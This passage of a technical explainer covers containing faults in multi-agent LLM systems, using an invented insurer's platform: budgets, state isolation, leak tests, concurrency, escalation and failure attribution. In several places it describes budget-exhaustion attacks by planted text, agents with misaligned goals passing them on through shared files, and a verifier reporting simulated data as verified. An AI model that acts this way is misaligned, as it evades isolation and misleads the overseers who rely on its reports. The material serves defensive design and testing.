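Khan also compiled the catalogue, mentioned earlier, of 63 incidents from 21 open-source agent projects between 2023 and 2026. In the most expensive, one user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Another user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, lost $235 in four days. In a third project, the component that observed the agents used up to 2 million tokens in a single call.

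Khan started with popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway spending. Khan then searched their public problem reports for words such as "budget" and "infinite loop" and found 110 relevant entries. Khan counts 63 as confirmed incidents, 28 as gaps that the software's maintainers acknowledged, 14 as requests for a budget feature and 5 as borderline.

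Two people independently sorted the entries into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, feature requests and maintainers' statements. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This score does not directly validate the count of 63 confirmed incidents, which comes from a separate grouping by Khan. Agreement on what had caused each overrun was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.44. The catalogue assigns 11 of the 110 entries to delegation problems, the group that includes the race, so that count is uncertain too.

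The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are, because Khan chose projects partly for having such problems, closed-source products are missing, and nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. A second search covered 20 highly starred projects, chosen without first looking for budget problems, and found relevant reports in 12 of them. Only one person labelled those reports, and a project with one report may have thousands of users who never had an overrun. Khan also found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is weak evidence about whether budgets work, since people rarely report a problem that a budget prevented.

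### What reservations cost and what they miss

A safe reservation has to be larger than most calls need. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5 times. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought the reservation close to the actual cost, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

Large reservations can slow the healthy agents that budgets are supposed to protect. Suppose the insurer's renewals agent has 100,000 tokens available, and each of its calls reserves 20,000 but uses 5,000. It can run only five calls at once, although its actual use would allow twenty.

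Some costs are hard to reserve for. Reasoning models work through a problem in text that the customer may never see but still pays for. According to Khan, this hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and the usual limit on answer length does not cap it. Khan recommends using the provider's limit on reasoning and adding that amount to the reservation. Costs can also go unrecorded when an agent cancels an answer partway through, because the final usage record may never arrive.

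A budget also depends on the provider reporting usage correctly. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported half the real cost, and 666 of them overspent, with a mean excess of 14% across the sessions. When it reported a fifth, every session overspent, by an average of 138%. Correcting the accounts against the true bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23%, but 593 sessions still overspent.

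### A defence against deliberate exhaustion

An attacker can try to use up an agent's budget, for example by planting huge blocks of text in the documents it reads. Chen, Lyu and colleagues designed *Bounded Autonomy* to counter such attacks. Their system divides a task into fixed steps and gives each step a token budget once, based on how many tokens similar steps needed in normal runs. Retrying, restarting or renaming a step does not give it a new budget. If a step runs out, it can draw on a small recovery pool, which all the steps share and the system never refills.

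They tested it on simulated customer-service tasks, such as airline bookings and retail orders, and compared it with an agent that had the same steps but no budgets. The table gives the results for the Qwen3.8-Flash model at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task without budgets | Reduction with budgets | Tasks completed without and with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | 76.9% | 3 percentage points fewer with budgets |
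| Planted text that stays in the agent's context | 274,700 | 22.5% | 57% and 43% |
| Repeated time-out errors | 218,300 | 5.1% | 43% and 48% |

The insurer's fault most resembles the repeated-error attack, against which the budgets saved least. That attack was mild, though, with at most four false errors per task. Without budgets, it added only about 39,000 tokens to the normal 179,400, and the defence saved about 11,000 of them. An endless loop would use far more, so the 5.1% saving is weak evidence of how well a budget would contain one.

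The recovery pool, which gives agents a second chance after they are cut off, greatly increased task completion under attack. Averaged over all attack intensities, the system completed 55–64% of tasks with the pool and 21–31% without it, depending on the attack. When there was no attack, the budgets did not reduce overall completion for either of the two models tested.

These results depend on accurate token counts and a gateway that the attacker cannot bypass or alter. The experiments support the claim that a budget limits what one agent consumes, but they measured only the task under attack, not whether other agents sharing the same allowance kept working.

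### A convincing record

To show that its budgets worked, the insurer needs a record that traces the reader agent's calls from the limit set on them to the bill for them, and that also covers the agents that were not at fault. The following entries would provide that record.

| Entry | Invented example | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Reader: 200,000 tokens a minute, in force since 1 March | Somebody changed the limit after the fault |
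| Agent identity | Document reader, copy 3 | Several agents used the same login |
| Reservation | 10:04:31, 20,000 tokens, before the call | The software counted only afterwards |
| Settlement | 10:04:38, 15,000 tokens used, 5,000 returned | Unused reservations piled up and blocked later work |
| Refusal | 10:04:40, 20,000 tokens requested, 15,000 left, call not sent | The limit raised an alarm but stopped nothing |
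| Reconciliation | 10:00 to 11:00, 24.6 million tokens for all six agents in both the insurer's log and the provider's usage record | Some retries bypassed the budget |
| Other agents' throughput | Renewals: 40 a minute before the fault and 40 during it | The limit held but the others still stalled |

The identity has to distinguish individual copies of an agent, as Reid and colleagues advise, because identical sub-agents would otherwise be impossible to tell apart in the log. A reservation with no settlement should stay visible as an uncertain call. The record is also less reliable if it can be altered later.

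A log without refusals is weak evidence, because the reader agent may never have reached its limit. A test should therefore push the reader well past 200,000 tokens a minute. It should also give the renewals agent a full queue, since an agent with little to do might have managed on 50,000 tokens even without the cap. During the test, the insurer's gateway should refuse the reader's excess calls while the provider accepts the renewals agent's calls. If the provider rejects the renewals agent's calls for exceeding the shared limit, the cap is not protecting them, even if the reader's account shows no problems.

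A complete record would still not show that the agents' actions were safe. As Zhang notes, a budget limits how much permitted work an agent may do, but does not give it permission to do that work. An agent can make a harmful payment with few tokens. The cap allows the reader agent twice the tokens it normally needs, which may be enough to keep misreading a claim every minute. If nothing else stops it, the first wrong payment will still go out at 10:30, with every agent within its budget.

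## Keeping agents' state separate, and testing the separation

Even within its budget, the document reader can damage other agents' work, for example by writing a wrong note to memory that the renewals agent also reads. To prevent this, the insurer needs state isolation, a design that stops one agent from reading or changing another's memory, files, credentials or queues except through declared channels.

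### What counts as state

An agent's state is the stored information that shapes its next action. The most obvious part is the conversation context, the text that the harness sends to the model with each call. Many agents also have a long-term memory, usually a database of notes that the software searches and copies into the context. State also includes files, caches (stored copies of recent results), credentials and queues of waiting work. *Always-On Agents*, a survey (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), adds things that people rarely call memory: permissions, lists of unfinished tasks, conditions that trigger an action, and commitments outside the system, such as a half-completed purchase.

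The survey's six questions about each item of state would be useful to a reviewer. What allows it to influence an action? Who may use it? Can it change? Where did it come from? Can anyone undo its effects? Is it evidence, a preference, a rule, a skill or a commitment to act?

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare the context to the working memory that an operating system gives each program and keeps separate from that of other programs. All four agent systems they studied put trusted and untrusted data into the same context, where the model receives everything as text. An agent system therefore has to separate the two kinds of data before they reach the context.

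### Ways to separate it

The method that takes the fewest resources is to filter a shared store. Each record carries its owner's label, and each search returns only the records that the searching agent may see. This works if every record has the right label and every route to the data applies the filter. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) describes a memory product that failed a test of whether it kept users' data separate, and a later issue report identified a search route without the agent filter.

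Owner labels can also fail. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a bug in software that extracted facts from users' notes and stored them without an owner. The system treated facts with no owner as memory for everyone. The developers caught the bug before it exposed any outside user, and fixed it with one line that copies the owner from the note to the fact. They also added tests, including one with a batch of notes from two users.

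Stronger methods depend on fewer pieces of code being right, but all of them leave something shared.

| Method | What it assumes | What the agents still share |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on a shared store | Correct labels, and a filter on every route | The database, its search index and its administrator login |
| Separate stores | Each agent has a login only for its own store | The database server and perhaps its backups |
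| Containers, which give each program its own view of files and processes | The operating system enforces the boundary, and no folder is open to both | The operating system's core |
| Virtual machines, each with its own operating system | The software that runs the machines keeps them apart | That software and the physical hardware |
| Separate accounts with a provider | No login works in both accounts | The provider's own systems |

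*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments on leaks between users in which separate stores, a filter by owner, or an ownership check on the returned text could each close the leak. A container does little if the agent inside it can still write to a shared database. The survey also describes experiments in which researchers gave agents misaligned goals and switched off their memory tool, and some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files.

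### Noninterference and the paired test

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a precise definition of separation in computer security called noninterference, which requires that one party's private activity have no effect on what another party can observe. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) groups noninterference with other definitions that compare a system's outputs when only a secret differs.

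For the claims platform, let r and r′ be two versions of the reader's private activity, with everything else the same. Let O be everything the renewals agent can observe, including search results, files and replies from tools. The reader does not interfere with the renewals agent if, for every such pair:

P(O | r) = P(O | r′)

The definition compares probabilities because an agent may behave differently each time it runs. It also covers every possible private activity, and no test can cover them all. So *PACE* (2026), a system that restricts agents' use of tools, treats the probabilistic version as a standard for comparison and does not claim to meet it.

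The insurer can still test part of the separation by processing the same 200 renewals from the same starting state, first with the reader healthy and then with it faulty. This test compares what the renewals agent retrieved, which tools it called and what premium it set, whereas the earlier version compared only speed. The faulty reader should misread amounts, and it should also write to its memory, create files and fill its queue, since these are the ways it might affect another agent.

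The model's randomness complicates the comparison. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends making tests reproducible by replacing the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns scripted answers. With mocks, any difference between runs in what the renewals agent retrieves probably comes from the surrounding software. But a mock can't show how the real model would react to stray text, so the insurer needs a second version of the test that uses the real model and adds an extra healthy run. Suppose 12 of the 200 renewals differ between the two healthy runs. Chance would explain 13 differences between a healthy run and the faulty one, but 40 would mean that something from the faulty agent is probably reaching the renewals agent.

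The comparison should go renewal by renewal, because averages can hide changes. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, changed only a random seed in a security test. Up to 17% of an agent's individual verdicts changed, but the attacks' overall success rate moved by at most five percentage points. They also gave seven AI judges the same evidence in a different order, and six changed their decisions on 17% to 91% of 98 proposed actions. A fault that reorders a shared queue could therefore change an agent's decisions even if every item in it is intact.

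### Marker tests

A marker test plants a unique string, often called a canary, in one agent's state and looks for it in the others'. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) ran one on their own live memory service. They created four groups of six agents. One agent in each group stored two secrets, one for its group and one for itself alone, and then all 24 agents searched for all eight secrets. Of these 192 searches, 28 should have found the secret and 164 nothing.

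The service leaked the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden searches and failed to return it in 4 of the 28 permitted ones. Those failures matter for the insurer's claim that the other agents keep working, because an agent that can't find its own memory can't do its work. Counting them also guards against passing a broken search that leaks nothing only because it returns nothing.

Fetching a record directly by its number was a separate weakness. The service identified the agent making the request but checked only which customer it belonged to, so an agent without permission could fetch another group's record. The operator fixed this the next day. In a repeat test, the service refused all 36 forbidden requests and allowed all 36 permitted ones.

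In another of their experiments, agents searched for 40 facts that belonged to a different group, and none of the 80 attempts succeeded. The first experiment had found a leak rate of 44% on the same service, so a team that ran only this one might have wrongly concluded that search was safe. Even without the first result, 0 leaks in 80 attempts is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 4.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. By the same formula, the insurer would need about 3,800 attempts without a leak to lower that limit to 0.1%.

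In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) built 1,000 scenarios for detecting privacy leaks between agents and found that audits of the final output alone missed 41.7% of violations. When testing separation, the insurer should therefore search internal messages, memories and tool calls as well as letters to customers.

An exact search will miss a secret that a model has rephrased. The extraction bug that lost Alice's label might also have kept the fact in her note but dropped a code attached to it. The insurer could plant an invented fact alongside the code, such as a claimant with an improbable name and a bill for $7,319.46, and ask the other agents about that claimant.

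### When two agents use the same record

Healthy agents can also damage each other's work if they read and write the same record at the same time. In this invented timeline, the assessor and the payment agent share a claim record at 9:40, before the reader's fault begins.

| Time | Payment agent | Assessor | Claim record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:40:00 | Reads the record and starts preparing the payment | | $900, unpaid |
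| 9:40:04 | | Corrects the amount | $840, unpaid |
| 9:40:09 | Pays $900 and saves its whole copy of the record | | $900, paid |

The payment agent acted on a stale read, a value that was no longer current, and the insurer overpaid by $60. The agent also overwrote the assessor's correction (a lost update), so the record now matches the wrong payment. Neither agent broke a rule or exceeded its permissions.

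Databases have the same problem, but agents make it worse because a model may take seconds or minutes to generate its answer. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, defines "stale-generation" as a case where a second agent writes between the first agent's read and write, and the value it writes differs from the one the first agent read. The timeline meets both conditions because the assessor's write at four seconds falls between the first agent's read at zero and its write at nine, and $900 differs from $840.

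Khan defines three related anomalies. An agent may call a tool that somebody removed while it was preparing the call, keep relying on another agent's work after the system withdraws it, or have its actions take effect in the wrong order.

Two standard remedies prevent stale reads. With locking, an agent reserves the record before reading it, and other agents wait until it has finished. With strict snapshot isolation, each agent works from a copy, and before saving the agent's work, the software checks whether anything the agent read has changed. If it has, the agent discards its work and starts again. Khan proved that working versions of both remedies always prevent stale reads in the shared store, and software checked every step of the proof. A looser version of snapshot isolation skips the check for operations that write nothing, and it let stale reads through in 3% of cases on one workload.

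In 300 sessions with OpenAI's GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the workload. Khan designed the 1% and 100% workloads to produce those extremes, so the figures do not indicate how common the problem is. After a stale read, the newer value would have changed the agent's decision anywhere from never to always, depending on the agent's role. Khan also reproduced a real lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, so the problem is not just hypothetical.

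Strict snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens on one workload, whereas locking multiplied token use by up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and 2.3 with Anthropic's Claude. Locking can also undermine containment, because a faulty agent that never releases its lock would keep healthy agents waiting. If the insurer uses locks, they need to expire.

Khan's proofs cover the shared store, but not effects outside it. In the timeline, a check at 9:40:09 would stop the payment agent from overwriting the record, but if the agent had already sent the $900, the money would still be gone. The insurer has to check the record before the payment as well as before the save.

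### Staged writes, commit checks and rollback

Databases handle such conflicts with transactions, which group several steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. Several teams adapted this idea to agents in 2026. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) point out that agents can conflict over prompts, memory and tool budgets as well as data, and often discover which resources they need only while they work. Their system gives agents separate versions of a workspace, keeps updates that pass validation, and discards failed attempts so that later steps do not build on them.

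Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, apply transactions to shared memory. An agent's new record first goes into a staging area, where the other agents normally cannot see it. Before the record becomes visible, the software makes four checks:

- The writer is confident enough, or the source has enough authority.
- The information is valid at the current time.
- It does not conflict with another record.
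- It does not derive from a record that the system is withdrawing.

A separate gate blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds, while relevant records are still in staging. If a record later proves wrong, the software follows the recorded links to everything derived from it. It revokes the beliefs and quarantines the summaries until it can rebuild them. It reverses tool actions where possible and logs the rest as irreversible.

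The team checked 5.5 million possible states of a small version of the protocol and found no violations of its main rules. The work also exposed a bug in which cancelling a transaction failed to clean up everything that depended on it. The team then compared MemTX with eight alternatives on 90 cases. A third of these were legitimate tasks, so that a method that blocked everything would not score well. MemTX came first with four of the five language models tested and statistically tied with the best alternative on the fifth. In 24 simulated refund episodes, it was the only method that never let a wrong irreversible action through with any of the models. But the team wrote the test cases to match the failures that MemTX addresses, so its lead may be smaller on faults that others choose.

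Every method, including MemTX, failed when an agent copied private content into a shared summary without declaring where it came from, because the software can follow only recorded links. Stale writes were also sometimes accepted, because an agent whose write was rejected as out of date could try again in a new transaction, where the software no longer detected that the write was late. Even the strictest gate requires only that some record in the store has passed every check, and that may not be the record behind the payment.

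The checks would probably not stop the reader's tenfold error, because the reader may be confident that the bill is for $8,400, the document is current, and no other record gives a different amount.

### How faulty memories spread

Once a wrong record gets into a shared memory, later agents tend to treat it as true. In 2025, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* found that an agent that stored its own flawed work could carry the errors into later tasks. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six agents share a memory for six rounds, then asked another agent questions it could answer only from that memory. If the memory held a false belief and nothing that contradicted it, the agent repeated the falsehood 97–99% of the time in all four model families they tested.

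Those figures describe an agent with no other evidence to check. *MemDoctor* (2026) found that distorted records raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points in that situation, but by only 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer. At the end of the dialogues, 80% of the distortions were still in memory.

Contamination does not always spread. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, tested whether a preference for long answers would pass from one agent to another through stored examples. The preference passed with an older DeepSeek model, but not with a newer one or in a single run with Claude Sonnet 4.6. That test covered a habit of style, which is different from a false fact. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that all 20 models tested were susceptible to some contamination, but that models corrected false facts that contradicted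 what they had learned in training. This would not help the insurer, because no model learned the cost of a particular customer's repair in training.

Rules about what may enter the memory help, but they can also keep out true claims. In the six-agent benchmark, rules that required independent sources admitted 12–31% of false claims but only 5–13% of true ones. Under a rule that accepted only sources labelled as authoritative, the agent answered 6–9% of questions with a falsehood, compared with 22–47% under the other rules that still let it answer. But this rule relied on the label, and the insurer would probably label its document reader as the authority on documents.

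*StateWise* (2026) found that deleting a wrong record reduced harm but left the agent without information it needed, whereas replacing the record with verified information let the agent finish the task safely. The insurer should therefore read the affected documents again instead of just clearing the reader's notes. To test the whole process, it could plant the kinds of fault used in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), which include a corrupted value, an outdated value, another user's record and an inaccurate summary.

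### An inventory of shared channels

Some of the worst leaks pass through infrastructure that wasn't built for communication. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) describes a 2023 incident at ChatGPT. The service saved time by reusing open connections to a cache. When it cancelled a request partway through, the unread reply stayed in the connection, and the next user to get that connection received it. The leaked data included names, billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, although the application's own code was correct.

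Model servers can leak data through similar channels. They often save time by reusing stored work for prompts that begin with the same text, and *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) cites research showing that this can reveal one customer's prompt to another. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* warns that a worker process may keep notes from one session and use them in the next.

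A reviewable design therefore lists every channel that two agents share, including those nobody intended for communication, and gives each an owner, a control and a test. The insurer's inventory might begin like this.

| Channel (invented example) | Owner | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Data team | Separate store for each agent | Plant a marker in the reader's store and search for it from every other agent |
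| Shared folder | Data team | Reader can write only to its own subfolder | Try to write elsewhere with the reader's login |
| Credentials | Security team | Separate login for each copy of an agent | Try the reader's login on the renewals store |
| Claim record | Claims team | Version check before each save and payment | Change a record while the payment agent is using it |
| Work queues | Platform team | Separate queue for each agent | Flood the reader's queue and compare the order of renewals |
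| Temporary memory of worker processes | Platform team | Fresh process for each task | Run a marked reader task, then a renewals task on the same machine |
| Connection pool | Platform team | Close any connection after a cancelled request | Cancel marked requests partway and inspect the next replies |
| Model provider's cache | Supplier manager | Contract term against sharing between accounts | Provider's evidence, because the insurer cannot inspect the cache |
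| Reader's results for the assessor | Claims team | Fixed fields for amount, date and claim number | Change the reader's private notes but not its results, and compare the assessments |

An empty cell in such a table is useful to a reviewer, especially in the owner column, since nobody is likely to maintain a control without an owner. The insurer should also compare the table with a record of the network connections and files the agents actually use, because a channel missing from the table has no test.

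### The channel that has to stay open

The last row of the inventory differs from the others because the assessor is supposed to read the reader's results. Full noninterference between the two would make the assessor useless. *AgentSecBench* (2026) uses a weaker standard, noninterference with permitted leakage, which allows information to pass where a policy permits it. The insurer's test follows this idea by keeping the reader's results fixed and changing only the reader's private notes. If the assessments change, information about the notes is reaching the assessor by some route other than the results.

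The platform could pass that test and still pay the wrong amount because, as Rushby recognised for aircraft, separation cannot protect a component from errors in data it is supposed to receive. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) argues for dividing work among restricted agents, but acknowledges that an agent may encode forbidden information in an allowed message, and that guarantees about individual components do not necessarily add up to a guarantee about the whole system. To prevent the wrong payment, the platform also has to detect the wrong amount before 10:30 and trace the claims that used it.

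## How anomalies are detected, judged and escalated

Detecting the wrong amounts prevents a wrong payment only if a person or program acts on the discovery before 10:30. The insurer therefore needs a workflow that runs from the first sign of trouble to the closing of the case. A reviewer can check this workflow if every stage has somebody responsible, a time limit, a default for when nobody answers, and a record. Times in this workflow are measured from 10:00, when the document reader goes wrong.

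| Stage (invented example) | Who or what acts | Time allowed | Default if nobody answers | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | A program compares recent amounts with the normal range | 11 minutes, to 10:11 | If the program itself goes silent, that raises an alert | Amounts, normal range, version of the check |
| Alert | The alerting system contacts the reviewer on duty | 1 minute, to 10:12 | A second reviewer gets the alert after 3 minutes | Time sent, time opened, who opened it |
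| Triage | The reviewer compares amounts with the original documents | 8 minutes, to 10:20 | The case goes to the shift manager as unconfirmed | Documents opened and what they showed |
| Decision | The shift manager chooses what to pause | 2 minutes, to 10:22 | The platform pauses the document reader and holds all its unpaid claims | Choice, reason and name |
| Action | The platform carries out the pause and the hold | 1 minute, to 10:23 | Without confirmation that both worked, all payments stop | Confirmation for the agent and each held claim |
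| Recovery | Claims staff read the held documents again | Same day | The claims stay on hold | Old and corrected amounts |
| Closure | The document reader's owner explains the fault and improves the checks | 5 working days | The agent stays paused and the case goes to the head of claims | Cause, claims affected, changes made |

The defaults apply when nobody answers an alert because the office is busy or empty. If the platform kept paying claims in that case, wrong payments would go out. Holding all payments prevents this, but it would also delay about seven correct claims from before the fault that are still waiting for payment at 10:23. The insurer can accept that delay because a late payment is easier to put right than a wrong one.

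Reid and colleagues recommend that human reviewers have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools or switch to manual working. Without that authority, reviewers can approve actions but can't meaningfully intervene.

### Broken limits and suspicious content

Some signals appear when an agent breaks a set limit, such as by exceeding its token budget, trying to open a forbidden file or leaving a required field empty. Software can detect these events easily, and they leave little room for dispute. Other signals depend on a judgement that the content looks wrong, which is far less certain. Reid and colleagues suggest checking each handoff between agents either with fixed rules or with a separate model that flags implausible outputs. Even a fixed rule about content can leave room for doubt. "Flag any repair above $5,000" is exact, but it would also flag a legitimate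 repair that cost $8,400.

In an experiment with deliberately faulty tools, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, agents reported explicit errors 91% of the time but wrong values that looked plausible only 59% of the time. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own first mistake in only about one run in seven. In 84% of the failed coding and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct.

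The insurer's document reader retries endlessly, so by 10:05 the gateway is refusing its calls above the limit, seven minutes before the alert about amounts. But an engineer who sees only a retry loop might restart the agent and close the case, leaving the tenfold error in the amounts in place. A sensible triage rule would be to check an agent's recent output after any alert about it, even one that seems to concern only tokens.

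### Time to effect

The time to effect is the time between a fault and the first protected action taken because of it, which is 30 minutes here. The workflow prevents every wrong payment if:

detection + triage + stopping < time to effect

Detection, including the alert, takes 12 minutes. Triage, including the decision, takes 10, and stopping takes 1. The total is 23 minutes, so the process finishes seven minutes before wrong payments would start at 10:30. If triage takes 25 minutes instead, the total is 38. Wrong payments then go out once a minute from 10:30, about eight in all, until the platform stops them at 10:38. If each resembled the $840 repair bill, the insurer would overpay by about $60,000.

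If the other times stay fixed, triage has to take less than 17 minutes. The default hold can enforce that limit because it takes effect at 10:22 even if the reviewer is still reading. An unanswered alert is therefore one of the most useful cases to test.

The insurer should record the slowest times as well as the averages. If detection usually takes 12 minutes but sometimes takes 20, the total in the slow cases is 31 minutes, which misses the deadline. The insurer also needs a separate calculation for letters, because a letter that leaves five minutes after the agent reads the claim will reach the customer whatever happens in triage, unless the insurer delays letters too.

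### False alarms and tired reviewers

Suppose the insurer's agents take 10,000 steps a day, of which 10 are faulty. A detector catches 90% of the faulty steps and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. Each day it raises 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are true. Most alerts are false even though the detector is fairly accurate, because sound steps outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1.

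Reviewers who have dismissed many false alarms may not examine the next alert carefully. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and how people come to trust automated output too much to check it independently. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to people for review can therefore make a system less safe. In that study, reviewers agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52) on which of 125 agent actions were risky, so no alert threshold is likely to satisfy all of them.

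Reviewers also need enough time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a simple condition for proper review:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. At 10 minutes each, 109 alerts a day need about 18 hours of reviewer time. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock, in shifts, meets the condition with about six hours to spare.

That is still too slow for the payment deadline, because alerts do not arrive at neat intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes S minutes, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before anyone starts work on one:

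wait = S × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, about 0.76, so the average wait is about 16 minutes. Adding ten minutes of triage brings the total to about 26 minutes, and the wrong payments go out even though the reviewer is working at full speed and has spare time over the day.

Cutting false alarms helps more than the gains from hiring reviewers would suggest. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of sound steps, reviewers would get about 19 alerts a day, nearly half of them true, and the average wait would fall below a minute. A false-alarm rate that low might justify using a detector that catches 80% of faults instead of 90%. It would miss two faults a day instead of one, but reviewers would reach the other eight in time.

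The 1% false alarm rate in this example may be too low for a model asked to judge whether work looks wrong. Rahman and colleagues had six models judge 600 software engineering runs, about half of which had failed. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but 39% of its alarms were false, which implies that it flagged about 55% of the sound runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 17% of the sound runs but caught only 32% of the failures. A 17% rate would give the insurer about 1,700 false alarms a day. Newer models may do better, and comparing a bill with a number is much easier than judging a long coding run. A narrow check on amounts is a better source of alerts than asking a model to look for anything odd.

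Risk tiers reduce the number of alerts that people must review. Reid and colleagues recommend that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, and that people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar, uncertain or likely to have a large effect. If 70 of the insurer's 109 alerts concerned drafts that a program could redo, the reviewer would have 39 left, and the average wait would drop to about two minutes.

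Reid and colleagues also recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the operator slows the agents, pauses the less important ones or brings in more reviewers. Pausing the renewals agent would reduce alerts but also stop healthy work, which the insurer has promised to continue. Extending the payment delay from 30 minutes to 45 would relieve the reviewers without stopping any agents, though every customer would wait longer.

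### What happened in 95 failed runs

Agents left to themselves rarely get from detecting a fault to recovering from it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in November 2026, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, taken from two public collections, Who&When and MAD. Most of the runs involved research questions or programming. A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude annotated each run. It read the whole log and filled in 38 fields, including where the fault began, whether anything in the log contradicted it, who noticed it and whether the response removed it. It had to give the place in the log for every step it cited, so that readers could check.

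The agent at fault or its orchestrator flagged a problem in 17 runs, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in three, for a total of 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response fully removed the faulty state and only four removed part of it. Typically, a new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same loop recurred in another form.

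In 68 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. According to the annotators, an independent judge reading the neglected evidence could have found the fault in 74% of runs, but nobody reran the agents with such a judge to test this.

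The absence of any successful removal is weaker evidence against the agents than it seems, because the sample contains only failed runs. If agents had noticed an error and fully corrected it, the run would probably have succeeded and would not be in the sample. The team also covered only part of the two collections and did not choose the runs at random. No people repeated Claude's annotation, and Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 of its 96 records. The team left out one of the 96 because the final answer was correct. In the 88 runs from Who&When, the step where Claude placed the start of the fault was within one step of the human label 59% of the time, although the two were not meant to match exactly.

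The runs also involved no human reviewers and changed no outside systems, so they are weak evidence of how well a staffed workflow would perform. They do suggest that the insurer should check its recovery records for corrections to the wrong amounts the assessor had already received, since restarting the document reader at 10:23 would not correct them.

### Working out which agent is at fault

Researchers call the search for the source of a failure "failure attribution". They usually look for the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step where a single correction would have turned failure into success.

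*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentLocate. A model reads the log and names an agent and a step as the cause of the failure. Three evaluators, which are copies of the model with different instructions, then examine the log again, and their votes are weighted by their reported confidence. The method then trains the first model on the results, and that model gives the final answer on new failures. The table shows AgentLocate's accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, when it reads each log in a single pass.

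| Benchmark | Failures it contains | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | 126, averaging about 9 steps | 69% | 38% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted | 58, averaging 50 steps | 63% | 17% |
| Aegis-Bench | 9,533, with deliberately inserted errors | 55% | Not labelled; correct agent and type of error, 11% |

AgentLocate generally beat the earlier methods, but current models could score higher, since the most capable model tested, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. The figures are also imprecise, because the hand-crafted test set has only about two dozen runs and each one moves the score by about four percentage points.

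Finding the source of a failure in longer logs remains hard, even with a newer model. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 naturally occurring failures, averaging 156 steps. Its best method, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the responsible role in 51% of them and the exact step in 24%. Always naming the role most often at fault in each source would have identified the correct role 40% of the time. Two human annotators studying the same run agreed on the role 66% of the time and on the step 40% of the time.

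The benchmarks also have flaws. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 26 of the 58 hand-crafted Who&When runs crashed when a provider's content filter rejected the orchestrator's call. In 25 of them the surrounding software then printed an answer that no agent had written, and in 21 the benchmark's labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator. A method can therefore score well by naming an agent that did not end the run.

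Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found other ways to score well without finding the error. On the Aegis benchmark, blaming every agent did about as well as GPT-4.1 on a measure that gives partial credit (49% and 50%). When the answer had to match the exact set of faulty agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. In one set of runs from another benchmark, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Models trained on those runs scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. The models had apparently learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped.

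Xia and colleagues found that most attribution methods tended to wrongly attribute failures to agents that verify or retrieve information late in a run, where earlier mistakes first become visible. On the claims platform, such a method could trace the document reader's mistake to the assessor. If staff then paused only the assessor, the document reader would go on misreading claims.

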